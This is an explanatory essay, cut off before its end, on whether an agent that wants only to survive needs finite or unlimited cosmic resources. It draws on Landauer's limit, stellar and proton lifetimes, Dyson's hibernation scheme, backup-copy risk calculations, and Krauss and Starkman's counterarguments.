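# Must an agent that only wants to survive gather cosmic resources? Stellar burnout, heat death and the aestivation hypothesis

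## What threatens anything that wants to last: burning stars, expanding space and heat death

A survival-only agent is a person, machine or civilization whose single final goal is its own continued existence. Even if it needs little more than a power source and some spare parts, the power source will run down, and in the long run so will everything that could replace it. Stars burn out, expanding space carries distant galaxies away, and the remaining energy spreads out until nothing can use it, a condition physicists call heat death. Working out how much of the universe such an agent needs therefore takes physics as well as the theory of rational choice. Published answers range from a small fixed store of resources to everything within reach.

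The physicist Freeman Dyson opened the modern discussion in 1979 with *Time without end*, where he argued that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy if it slept for longer and longer stretches. The cosmologists Krauss and Starkman (1999) argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilization must eventually end. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that old civilizations might gather matter early and then stay inactive until the universe has cooled. They offered this as an answer to the Fermi question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, although some could have had a head start of a billion years or more. Rival answers are that intelligence is very rare or short-lived, or that stars are too far apart to travel between.

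Whether an agent that only wants to survive must gather cosmic resources depends largely on what kind of goal survival is. A satiable goal can be fully met with a finite amount of resources, after which more adds nothing. Someone who wants to catch the eight o'clock train, for example, needs only one ticket. An open-ended goal is served a little better by every further unit of resources, like a collector's goal of owning as many stamps as possible. Survival could be open-ended, though it at first seems satiable, if each extra tonne of fuel lets the agent last longer. Whether it does depends on how much energy it takes to keep something running.

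### Order, noise and the price of erasing a bit

A tank with hot water at one end and cold water at the other can drive an engine. Once the water has mixed, the engine stops, even though the tank holds as much energy as before. Mixing has increased the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit the way a system looks from outside. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny, brief fluctuations.

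Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work, and mixing the water destroyed it. A related quantity, negentropy, is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, measured here in bits. A computer memory with a million cells has a million bits of negentropy when every cell is set to zero and none when the cells hold random digits. A computer can use this kind of order in place of energy to perform operations. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of an ordered collection of atomic spins, though creating one takes physical work unless it already exists in nature.

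Anything that works depends on some kind of order, and noise keeps disturbing it. In a memory, an energy barrier separates the state that stands for 0 from the state that stands for 1. Heat occasionally pushes a bit over the barrier, with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height and T the temperature. Cooling the memory or raising the barrier makes these errors far rarer. The bit can still cross the barrier by quantum tunnelling, which making the bit heavier and larger suppresses but doesn't eliminate. Dyson calculated that solid matter flows like a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years, so the structure around the memory isn't permanent either.

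To last, a system must therefore find and repair its errors. The simplest method is to keep three copies of each bit, compare them and overwrite the odd one out. The comparison produces a record of which copy was wrong, and a machine with limited memory has to erase that record before it can check again. The repair moves the disorder introduced by noise from the data into the record, and erasing the record has to move it into the surroundings.

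Wiping the record is an example of bit erasure, the resetting of a bit to a known value. Before the reset the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Two possibilities have become one, so the entropy of the memory has dropped by k ln 2. By the second law the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T means that they receive heat of at least

E = kT ln 2.

Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). At that temperature the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 4 × 10²² bits. The limit applies to erasing bits, but *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) stresses that keeping a bit in an ideal stable memory takes no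 energy.

Laboratory tests support the limit. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first of them, in which a tiny particle sat in one of two wells separated by a barrier, and its position served as the bit. To erase the bit, the experimenters drove the particle into a chosen well wherever it had started, and they filmed its path with a fast camera to calculate the heat. Slower erasure produced less entropy, and in tests of this kind the heat approaches kT ln 2 from above. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an apparent exception, in which erasure with two wells of unequal size took less work than kT ln 2. This doesn't violate the second law, because moving the particle back from the roomier well to the narrower one takes correspondingly more work.

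A computer can avoid much of this energy use by not discarding information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough of the input for the step to run backwards. A machine can do any computation reversibly by storing every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then retracing its steps until its working memory is back in its original state. In principle, the logical steps themselves then require no minimum amount of energy, provided that the machine runs slowly enough.

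Two operations still require energy, as Sandberg and colleagues explain: creating blank memory and correcting errors. Creating N blank bits takes at least N times kT ln 2 of energy, so an agent that keeps taking in new information has to use energy to make space for it or forget something old. Error correction requires energy because it is irreversible. A machine can postpone using that energy by moving each faulty bit into a spare one, but eventually the spares run out and it has to reset them.

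Refrigerating its memory does not let an agent erase information with less energy either. Suppose the memory is at 1 K and the surroundings are at 2.7 K. An erasure in the memory releases less heat, but a refrigerator must pump that heat into the warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator discharges 2.7 times as much heat as it removes, which equals the heat the erasure would have released without refrigeration. The minimum energy for erasure therefore depends on the temperature of the coldest natural heat bath available, meaning surroundings so large that absorbing heat does not change their temperature.

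### Dying stars and a cooling sky

Free energy is abundant in today's universe because hot stars shine into a cold sky. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, worked out how long this will last. A star like the Sun burns hydrogen for about 10 billion years, and less massive stars last much longer, with lifetime growing roughly as the inverse third or fourth power of mass. Stars below about a quarter of the Sun's mass also mix their contents from centre to surface, so they can burn nearly all their hydrogen, while the Sun can use only what lies near its core. A star of a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts some 10¹³ years before it fades into a white dwarf, a dense and slowly cooling remnant. About 80 percent of all stars ever formed have barely begun to age.

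Galaxies are using up the gas that new stars form from. At present rates, a typical disk galaxy would exhaust its gas in 5 to 15 billion years. But star formation slows as the gas thins, and dying stars return part of their material, so Adams and Laughlin put the end of ordinary star formation as late as 10¹⁴ years from now. White dwarfs will then hold nearly nine tenths of the mass that stars leave behind. Even then, a small new star will occasionally form when two brown dwarfs, objects too small to ignite, collide and merge.

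Long before then, expansion will have put most other galaxies out of reach. Matter thins out as space grows, but in the simplest theory dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density. As matter becomes negligible, the expansion rate H settles at a constant, and distances between unbound galaxies grow exponentially, as e^(Ht). A galaxy at distance d recedes at speed Hd, which equals the speed of light c at distance c/H. Krauss and Starkman put this horizon at about 18 billion light-years. In a universe expanding at that constant rate, no signal or spacecraft leaving today can reach a galaxy already beyond the horizon.

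Galaxies beyond our neighbourhood will fade from view as they approach the horizon. Krauss and Starkman calculated that in about 150 billion years the expansion will have stretched their light by a factor of 5,000, and that it will stretch it by another factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years after that. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from these galaxies would have wavelengths longer than the width of the horizon. Only matter that gravity already holds together will stay together. Krauss and Starkman's estimate treated everything within about 30 million light-years as safe from the expansion, but Sandberg and colleagues cite later work in which the Local Group, the Milky Way and its near neighbours, separates even from the surrounding Virgo supercluster.

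The same stretching cools the background radiation, whose temperature falls in proportion as distances grow. Once dark energy dominates, it halves roughly every 10 to 12 billion years. If nothing else filled empty space, it would approach absolute zero, and with it the price of an erasure. But quantum theory predicts that a horizon of this kind gives off faint thermal radiation of its own, much as the horizon of a black hole does. Its temperature is the de Sitter temperature, after the astronomer Willem de Sitter, who first described a universe driven by such a constant energy:

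T = ħH / (2πk).

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. With H at about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second, the formula gives the value that Sandberg and colleagues use, 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The background radiation's temperature must halve about a hundred times to fall that low, which takes a little over a trillion years (Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion). Landauer's limit is then about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit, lower than today's by a factor of 10³⁰ but still above zero. An agent also cannot get usable energy from the horizon's radiation. Krauss and Starkman point out that cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it takes more free energy than the warming could return.

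This lowest temperature depends on dark energy staying constant. If its density faded, H would keep falling and the temperature would fall with it.

Adams and Laughlin distinguished two meanings of heat death. In the classical nineteenth-century picture, everything reaches a single temperature and no engine can run. They argued that a universe that keeps expanding never quite reaches this state, because its temperature keeps changing. It can still reach what they called cosmological heat death, in which expansion continues but no process produces more entropy, so nothing does any work. They wrote shortly before astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and left open whether a universe dominated by dark energy would end this way.

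### A timetable, and the uncertain life of the proton

Most of the dates below come from Adams and Laughlin. These dates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and they hold only if the laws of physics do not change.

| Years from now | Event | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | The smallest of today's stars run out of hydrogen | Models of stars |
| 10¹⁴ | Ordinary star formation is over | Supply and recycling of gas |
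| 10¹⁹ | Most stars have escaped from their galaxies | Chance encounters between stars |
| More than about 10³⁴, if ever | Protons decay | Unknown physics |
| 10⁶⁵ | Black holes of the Sun's mass evaporate | Hawking radiation |
| 10⁸³ | Black holes of a million Suns evaporate | Hawking radiation |
| 10⁹⁸ | Black holes with the mass of a galaxy evaporate | Hawking radiation |

Galaxies break up because stars that pass near one another exchange energy. Occasionally a star gains enough to escape, while others sink towards the central black hole, which may end up with 1 to 10 percent of the galaxy. The black hole then loses mass through Hawking radiation, the thermal glow that quantum theory predicts for black holes. The time this takes grows as the cube of the mass. None of the black holes in the table has begun to shrink. A black hole of the Sun's mass is colder than a ten-millionth of a kelvin,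 so for now it absorbs more energy from the background radiation than it gives off.

The entry for protons is the least certain, and it matters to anyone planning a long-lived store because every atom contains at least one proton. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay into lighter particles, but nobody has seen this happen. The best place to look is Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of pure water under a mountain in Japan, with thousands of light sensors that can detect the flash a decay would cause. The standard analysis uses 22,500 tonnes of that water, which contain about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If the average proton lifetime were 10³³ years, seven or eight of them would decay every year.

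*Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) still gives the strongest limit for a single kind of decay, a lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years at 90 percent confidence for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. For other routes, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, found a limit of 7.2 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and two neutral pions. Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, found a limit of 1.72 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and an unseen massless particle. Each limit applies only to its own route, so the lower numbers do not weaken the 2020 result, and 2.4 × 10³⁴ years is a limit on the proton's total lifetime only if nearly all decays produce a positron and a single neutral pion.

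Liu and colleagues note that such limits already rule out the simplest unified theories. More elaborate theories remain possible, and Adams and Laughlin found mechanisms that would put proton decay anywhere from 10³² to 10²⁰⁰ years away. They assumed 10³⁷ years for their own timetable. On that assumption, planets disintegrate by about 10³⁸ years and white dwarfs by 10³⁹. For much of the time before that, proton decay keeps a white dwarf glowing at around 400 watts.

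If the proton is stable, as Dyson assumed for simplicity, solid matter might last enormously longer. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that white dwarfs could last up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years before slow nuclear fusion destroyed them. Its own calculation gives a shorter lifetime, because the curvature of space around any dense body would create particles and drain the body's mass, much as Hawking radiation drains a black hole. Neutron stars would be gone after about 10⁶⁸ years, and white dwarfs, being less dense, would last longer but not for ever. The calculation treats each star as a ball of uniform density, and nobody has observed the effect.

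## The case that a small, finite store is enough

Stars will burn out and most galaxies will move out of reach, but an agent that only wants to survive needs only enough free energy for itself, and in a cooling universe that may be very little. Dyson's argument for this depends on how steeply the energy needed for thinking falls with temperature. But energy alone doesn't protect an agent against accidents. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how many spare copies of itself an agent would need to have a chance of lasting forever, and found that the number grows extremely slowly.

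### Colder life runs slower and uses less energy

Dyson first asked whether consciousness depends on the particular matter in a brain or only on its structure. If it depends on the matter, life needs liquid water and a constant supply of free energy, so any finite store runs out. Dyson adopted the working hypothesis that it depends only on structure. A mind could then continue in a computer, or in something like the intelligent cloud of interstellar dust that the astronomer Fred Hoyle invented for a novel.

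He then proposed what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Imagine copying a creature quantum state by quantum state, so that every energy in the copy is a fraction λ of the corresponding energy in the original. If the copy's surroundings are colder by the same factor, the hypothesis says that the copy is alive and has exactly the same experiences, but at λ times the speed. With λ = 1/10, a creature that lives at 300 K becomes one that lives at 30 K and takes ten seconds over a thought that used to take one. In symbols,

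H_c = λUHU⁻¹,

where H is the Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that represents the creature's energy and governs how it changes, H_c is the copy's Hamiltonian, and U translates the states of the original into states of the copy.

Quantum mechanics makes this hypothesis plausible, because a system's energy sets the rate at which its state changes. If all the energies shrink tenfold, the same sequence of states takes ten times as long. Freese and Kinney's *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* derives the same proportion from the uncertainty principle, since an operation that involves an energy of about kT takes at least about ħ/kT. Nobody can test the hypothesis at present. Dyson applied it to a series of different creatures, each built for its own temperature, and not to an existing animal that cools down. A lizard's metabolism, for example, slows exponentially rather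 than proportionally as its temperature drops.

If the hypothesis is right, years are a poor measure of how long something has lived. Dyson replaced them with subjective time, which counts moments of experience:

u = f ∫ T dt.

Here T is the creature's temperature and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second, which makes one moment last one second at 300 K.

The energy cost follows from the entropy that each moment produces, which Dyson called the creature's complexity, Q. A human body gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which comes to roughly 10²³ bits per moment. For the whole human species he took 10³³ bits. This covers people's own metabolism and leaves out their industry. Getting rid of Q bits of entropy at temperature T takes an energy of about kQT, and moments pass at a rate of fT per second, so the power the creature needs is

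P = kfQT².

Halving the temperature halves both the energy used per thought and the number of thoughts per second, so the power falls to a quarter.

If the temperature falls with time as t^(−a), with a greater than 1/2 but no greater than 1, subjective time adds up without limit while the total energy used stays finite. Freese and Kinney call this combination Dyson's condition and treat it as the test of whether life can go on forever. But Dyson saw that slowing down alone could not satisfy it for long.

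### Why slowing down fails and hibernation works

A creature has to get rid of its waste heat, and in empty space it can do so only by radiating. Dyson proved that the thermal radiation from a body containing N electrons cannot exceed a limit proportional to N and to the cube of the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore cuts the heat produced to a quarter but cuts the capacity to radiate it to an eighth. At some point the creature produces heat faster than it can lose it, and it can cool no further. Dyson put the lowest possible temperature at about

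T = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K.

For the human species, he compared Q = 10³³ with the 10⁴² electrons in the Earth's biosphere, which gives a limit of 10⁻²¹ K. More electrons would lower the limit, but a finite stock of matter contains only so many. Reducing Q would also lower it, but the society would have to be simpler.

A society stuck at its lowest temperature uses energy at a constant rate, so it eventually exhausts any finite store. At 10⁻²¹ K, Dyson's formula gives a rate of only about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ watts for all of humanity. A single moment of consciousness would last some 10¹⁶ years, but the society would still have a finite number of them.

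Dyson's remedy was hibernation. The society is active for a fraction g of the time and sleeps for the rest, while its radiator stays at temperature T and sheds heat throughout. A radiator too weak for continuous activity can then clear the heat from a short active period during the long sleep that follows. The average power becomes kfQgT², and the lowest permitted temperature falls to g times its previous value. If the society sleeps more as it gets colder, this limit falls along with the temperature, so the cooling can continue indefinitely.

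To see whether the sums work out, let T and g both fall as t^(−a). Subjective time accumulates at a rate proportional to gT and energy use is proportional to gT², so

subjective time ∝ ∫ t^(−2a) dt,

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3a) dt.

The integral of t^(−s) to infinity is finite only if s is greater than 1. Subjective time is therefore unlimited if a is at most 1/2, and the total energy used is finite if a is greater than 1/3. With any value in that range, such as the 3/8 Dyson chose, an agent can live forever on a finite store of energy.

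The society must also stay warmer than the background radiation, or it could not radiate away its heat. In an expanding universe dominated by matter, the background cools as t^(−2/3), faster than the society does on Dyson's schedule, so this condition gets easier to meet over time.

With a = 3/8, subjective time grows as the fourth root of the universe's age. The energy needed for the nth moment falls as n^(−3/2), so infinitely many moments can use a finite total amount of energy, because the series 1 + 0.35 + 0.19 + 0.125 + … never exceeds 2.62.

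When the universe is 10,000 times its present age and ordinary star formation is ending, a society on this schedule would be living at about 9.5 K. It would be awake 3 percent of the time, and each waking thought would take about half a minute. On average, it would use about a thirty-thousandth as much power as it does now. It would already have used two thirds of its energy, but on these assumptions the remaining third would be enough for everything afterwards.

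### A few hours of sunlight

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules in total from now to the end of time, which he described as about what the Sun radiates in eight hours. At the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, it is closer to four and a half hours, and using the modern value for the age of the universe in his formula gives about ten hours. The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but no plausible correction makes it large by astronomical standards.

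Fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, so supplying Dyson's total would take about 10¹⁶ kilograms of hydrogen. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the hydrogen in the Earth's oceans. A society that stayed awake at 300 K would use up the same fuel in around 50 billion years. Dyson estimated that the energy in a single galaxy could forever support a society 10²⁴ times as complex as ours.

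Dyson wanted more for his descendants than survival. A society with a fixed number of atoms has limited digital memory, and he thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one had to erase one's origins to make room for new experience. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, observers can measure the angle to more and more digits, so the memory's capacity grows with the logarithm of time. He also calculated that two distant societies, each with a kilogram of electrons in its radio equipment, could exchange an unlimited amount of information using about 10⁹ watt-years of energy, roughly what one large power station generates in a year.

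These are estimates of what known physics permits. Dyson acknowledged that he had not designed the radio equipment and had no idea whether muscles, nerves or brains could have working equivalents near absolute zero.

The estimates also depend on the kind of universe. Dyson assumed an open one, which expands forever, and left out dark energy. Noyes and Lindesay point out in *Scientific Eschatology* that no observations supported including it in 1979. If dark energy stays constant, no agent can cool below the de Sitter temperature, so its energy use per moment eventually stops falling and an endless life again needs infinite energy.

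Freese and Kinney found that the scheme can work if dark energy weakens. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density never changes. If w is constant and even slightly above −1, the temperature of the horizon's radiation falls in inverse proportion to time. That is faster than Dyson's schedule requires, so his condition holds. If w changes, whether the scheme works depends on how quickly dark energy weakens.

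Astronomers do not yet know whether dark energy is changing. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the original evidence came from combined data on galaxy surveys, exploding stars and the cosmic microwave background, which favoured a changing density at up to 4.2 standard deviations. The paper also reports an analysis that found no evidence of change. Even if a change were confirmed, the distant future would remain uncertain, because the observations cover only the past.

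Another objection to Dyson's scheme, from Krauss and Starkman, is that hibernation fails in any expanding universe. Dyson (2001) replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* that their argument holds for digital life but not analog life.

### How backup copies beat bad luck

A society with enough fuel for eternity can still be destroyed by an asteroid. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in each period, whether a period is a year or a century. Its chance of surviving n periods is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent after 100 periods and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Reducing the risk to one in a million only postpones destruction. As long as the risk per period stays constant and above zero, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

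The risk therefore has to keep falling, and fast enough. Eubanks's *Survival Strategies* (2008) illustrates this with a quantity called "years at risk", the number of years at the initial level of danger that would be as deadly as the agent's whole future. If the agent's safety improves quickly, an infinite future can be no more dangerous than two and a half years at the starting level.

Copies offer a way to bring the risk down. Let each copy have a probability µ of being destroyed in a period, and let the copies sit far enough apart that no accident affects more than one of them. Whenever an accident destroys a copy, the agent makes a new one from a survivor. The agent dies only if all N copies vanish in the same period, which has probability µ^N. With µ at 1 percent and three copies, that is one in a million. The probability of lasting forever is then the infinite product

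P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …,

where N(t) is the number of copies in period t.

If the number of copies stays fixed, every factor is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero. For the product to stay above zero, the risks µ^N(t) must have a finite sum. If they do, then after some point the remaining risks add up to less than, say, 1 percent, and an agent that survives until then has at least a 99 percent chance of never dying.

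Adding one copy every period is more than enough to give data a chance of lasting forever. Eubanks considered hard drives so unreliable that each has an even chance of failing every year. If the data's owner starts with one drive, adds another each year and replaces the failures, the data has about a 29 percent chance of never being lost.

Sandberg and Armstrong showed that far slower growth will do. Suppose the agent adds one copy each time its age is multiplied by some number a, so that N(t) is the logarithm of t to base a. The risk in period t is then

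µ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a µ),

which is a power of t. The sum is finite if that power is below −1, and this happens whenever a is greater than 1 and less than 1/µ. With a 1 percent risk per copy, a can be anything up to 100. Adding a copy at every tenfold increase in age is enough, while adding one only at every thousandfold increase is too slow.

Take the tenfold case and start with a single copy, so that N(t) = 1 + log₁₀ t. The risk in period t is 0.01/t², and the chance of lasting forever is

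(1 − 0.01/1²) × (1 − 0.01/2²) × (1 − 0.01/3²) × … ≈ 0.984.

More than half of the total danger comes in the first period, when the agent has only one copy. After ten billion periods it has eleven copies. The table compares this policy with keeping a fixed number of copies, again assuming a 1 percent risk per copy per period. The zeros stand for chances smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰.

| Periods survived | One copy | Three copies | Five copies | 1 + log₁₀ t copies |
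|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 98.4% (3 copies by then) |
| 1 million | 0 | 37% | 99.99% | 98.4% (7 copies) |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 37% | 98.4% (11 copies) |
| 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.4% (13 copies) |

The formula usually gives a fractional number of copies. If the agent always rounds down, its chance of lasting forever is about 90 percent, and if it always rounds up, about 99 percent. Starting with three copies and then adding more at the same pace raises the chance to 99.9998 percent. With eleven copies, the agent has to replace only about one every nine periods.

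The logarithm has no upper limit, so an agent that wants a chance of lasting forever under a constant risk per copy needs a stock of matter that keeps growing. Lasting for any finite span takes much less matter. A fixed set of 51 copies, each with the same 1 percent risk per period, would have about a 99 percent chance of lasting 10¹⁰⁰ periods.

The need for growth disappears if µ, the danger to each copy, fades with time. Sandberg and Armstrong note that if µ falls faster than 1/t, the total risk is finite and even a single copy has a chance of lasting forever. If µ falls exactly as 1/t, one backup is enough. For slower declines they prescribe logarithmic growth, but an agent that replaces its losses every period can manage with less. For example, if µ falls as one over the square root of t, the risk of losing all three of an agent's copies in the same period falls as t^(−3/2). The sum of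 those risks is finite, so three copies are enough for a chance of lasting forever.

All this assumes that the survival of a copy counts as the survival of the agent. Eubanks gives an original oil painting as a case where it doesn't. An agent that cannot copy itself has to become steadily better at foreseeing danger, which Eubanks illustrates with a simple game. In each round the environment is deadly, helpful or neutral, and the agent either engages with it or sits the round out, which is safe but adds no lifespan. Suppose the environment is helpful in every even-numbered or prime-numbered round and deadly in all the others. An agent that has noticed only the even numbers can live forever by engaging in those rounds and sitting out the rest. It needs to understand only one safe pattern that never ends, which can be much simpler than understanding its whole environment.

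### Paying for the copies

Dyson's energy budget and the backup policy are compatible only under certain conditions. To replace a lost copy, the agent has to write its data onto matter in an unknown state. By Landauer's limit, the minimum energy this takes is proportional to the temperature. If accidents happen at a constant rate, the number of replacements grows at least in proportion to time. The temperature on Dyson's schedule falls only as t^(−3/8), too slowly to offset this, so the total energy used for replacements grows without limit.

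A finite store is enough, however, if accidents come mainly from the agent's own activity, so that the risk is constant per moment of subjective time. Moments become rarer as the agent sleeps more, and the energy each one uses falls as n^(−3/2). Even multiplied by a number of copies that grows logarithmically, that energy adds up to a finite total. A cold, sleeping machine probably breaks down less often than a busy one, but sleep doesn't prevent collisions or the slow decay of its materials.

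### When one accident can destroy every copy

The calculation also depends on accidents striking the copies independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call a very hard problem in practice. Copies that orbit the same unstable star may die together, and a large collection of backups could attract attackers. The agent can compensate for partial correlation by keeping more copies. If half of the copies always share one another's fate and the other half are independent, 20 copies give the same protection as 11 fully independent ones. Even if correlation squares the number of copies needed, so that 11 becomes 121, that number still grows very slowly over time. The agent has to add copies at a steady rate only if correlation makes the number needed exponential in the original number.

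A common-mode risk, a danger that can destroy all copies at once, is much more serious. Some of these risks come from inside the scheme. The system that checks for lost copies might miss one, or replace it with a faulty version and then spread the fault. Sandberg and Armstrong propose having several independent management systems, with a higher-level system that repairs them, and letting this hierarchy grow slowly too.

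Adding copies does not protect the agent against common-mode risks from outside, which can destroy every copy at once. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet hitting a planet that holds them all. If such a catastrophe has a constant chance ε per period, the chance of surviving n periods is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, however many copies there are, and this shrinks to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a billion in the worked example, then after about 3,200 periods, when the agent has four or five copies, the chance of losing them all to separate failures has fallen below the chance of losing them all to a single catastrophe. Further copies then add almost nothing, and the agent can expect to last about a billion periods. To last longer, it has to reduce ε, for instance by spreading its copies over more planets or stars.

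Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually puts new material out of reach. Neither limit would much affect an agent whose number of copies grows only logarithmically with time. Sandberg and Armstrong regard the decay of matter as the ultimate common-mode risk, since it would affect every copy wherever it was, and adding more would not help. If protons last about 10³⁷ years, an agent that adds a copy at each tenfold increase in its age in years will have 38 copies when its atoms begin to disintegrate.

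## The case that every finite store runs out

Dyson's scheme works only if each thought can use less energy than the one before, with no lower limit. Krauss and Starkman argued that there is a lower limit, certainly if dark energy is constant and probably in any expanding universe. If they are right, a finite store of energy can power only a finite number of thoughts, and an agent that wants more has to find more fuel.

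### How much energy anyone can collect

If dark energy is constant, the supply is finite because a civilization can reach only the matter inside its horizon. Krauss and Starkman wanted a result that also held in universes where the horizon keeps growing and eventually includes unlimited matter. In those universes, the matter is hard to collect because it keeps thinning out.

Suppose the civilization turns everything it collects into more collecting machines. Let M be their total mass, V the volume of space that each kilogram of machinery clears per second, and ρ the density of matter. Then

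dM/dt = MVρ.

In a flat universe that contains only matter, the density ρ falls as 1/t². If V, the volume each kilogram of machines clears per second, stays constant, the mass of the machines grows in proportion to e^(−C/t), where C is a constant, and levels off at a finite value. For the mass to grow without limit, V would have to increase at least in proportion to time.

Krauss and Starkman found no way to collect an unlimited amount of energy. A machine that uses short-range forces can, at best, collect what lies within a fixed volume. Gravity reaches further, but each object's pull competes with that of the matter around it, and beyond some distance the expansion of the universe overcomes it. In a flat universe containing only matter, ever larger structures might keep collapsing, but the largest would become black holes and swallow anyone living in them.

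Radiation is easier to collect because it travels to the collector. The best conceivable trap is a black hole, whose area grows as the square of its mass. Even a black hole would gather only a finite amount unless it started with roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. The paper also considers cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy that could stretch across the universe. Pairs of black holes would eventually form along them and consume them, so nobody could mine them forever.

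Dyson had assumed a finite store from the start, so this part of the argument does not weaken his. But it does mean that even an agent that gathered everything within reach would have only a finite amount, and whether that could last forever depends on how low its energy use can go.

### Who wakes the sleeper?

If dark energy is constant, hibernation soon stops helping. Once an agent has cooled to the de Sitter temperature, longer sleeps only space its remaining moments further apart. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson's formula gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per moment at that temperature. His supply of 6 × 10³⁰ joules would then run out after about 10⁵⁰ moments.

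Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation fails even in universes without this lowest temperature, because something has to wake the sleeper. An ordinary alarm clock is a machine with some complexity, so if it obeys Dyson's scaling hypothesis, it has a lowest working temperature and therefore a minimum power. It has to stay on while the society sleeps, and over an endless future it drains the store. They argued that even a clock that used energy only at the moment of waking would eventually exhaust the store, because it would have to ring infinitely often.

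The clock can also break. Cold protects it from thermal faults but not from quantum ones, and a clock built from a finite number of particles cannot be made arbitrarily reliable. If it fails, the agent never wakes up, because nobody else is awake to repair it.

Spare clocks help less than backup copies do elsewhere, because Dyson's sleeps keep getting longer. Suppose each of ten clocks has an even chance of surviving one sleep. The chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000, and the society can replace the broken ones when it wakes. If a later sleep is ten times as long and the clocks fail at the same rate per year, each has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. Ten clocks then give the society about a 1 percent chance of waking up, and it would need about 7,000 clocks to be as safe as before. A machine that repaired the clocks during the sleep would solve this problem, but it would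 use energy throughout.

Getting rid of heat also becomes harder. Dyson's limit on how fast a body can radiate is too high at very low temperatures. At the 10⁻²¹ K that he calculated for a human society awake all the time, thermal radiation has a typical wavelength of about 300 light-years, far longer than any likely radiator. A body also has discrete energy levels. When the thermal energy kT drops well below the gap E between them, the power the body radiates is multiplied by a factor of about e^(−E/kT). That factor is 1 in 22,000 for a gap of 10kT and about 1 in 10⁴³ for a gap of 100kT. Krauss and Starkman saw only one remedy, a radiator that grows along with the universe.

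### Why a finite machine runs out of steps

Reversible computing is a possible way around this because its logical steps need no minimum energy if the machine runs slowly enough, but the machine has to exchange heat with its surroundings. Krauss and Starkman calculated that a body will absorb only a finite number of photons from the background radiation over the whole future. After some date it will probably never absorb another, which would end its thermal contact with the background.

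Memory is a more basic obstacle. An agent made of finite matter that keeps observing its surroundings or starting new calculations must eventually erase some of its memory, which gives off heat. A mind could avoid this by repeating the same thoughts forever. The paper allows that such an existence, "even nirvana", might be possible, but does not count it as life. An agent that counted this loop as survival would escape the objection, though it would still have to correct errors in its memory.

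The paper's most general argument holds whatever the details of the clocks or radiators. Each irreversible step gives off heat, leaving the whole system, including its fuel, with less energy. To take infinitely many such steps, the system needs infinitely many states of ever lower energy. The total energy given off could still be finite if the steps shrank fast enough, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on. But a system confined to a fixed volume has only finitely many quantum states below any given energy, so it eventually reaches its lowest state, the ground state, and has no heat left to give off.

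For the Earth's slowest vibration, which takes about 54 minutes per cycle, the gap between energy levels equals the typical thermal energy of a body at about 10⁻¹⁴ K. Far below that temperature, a solid planet of the same size would hardly vibrate at all. Other parts of the planet, such as its electrons, can have much more closely spaced levels, but they too have a smallest gap as long as the planet keeps its size and composition.

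### More fuel buys more time

If an agent's power use cannot fall below some minimum P, a store of energy E keeps it going for a time of roughly

lifetime ≈ E / P.

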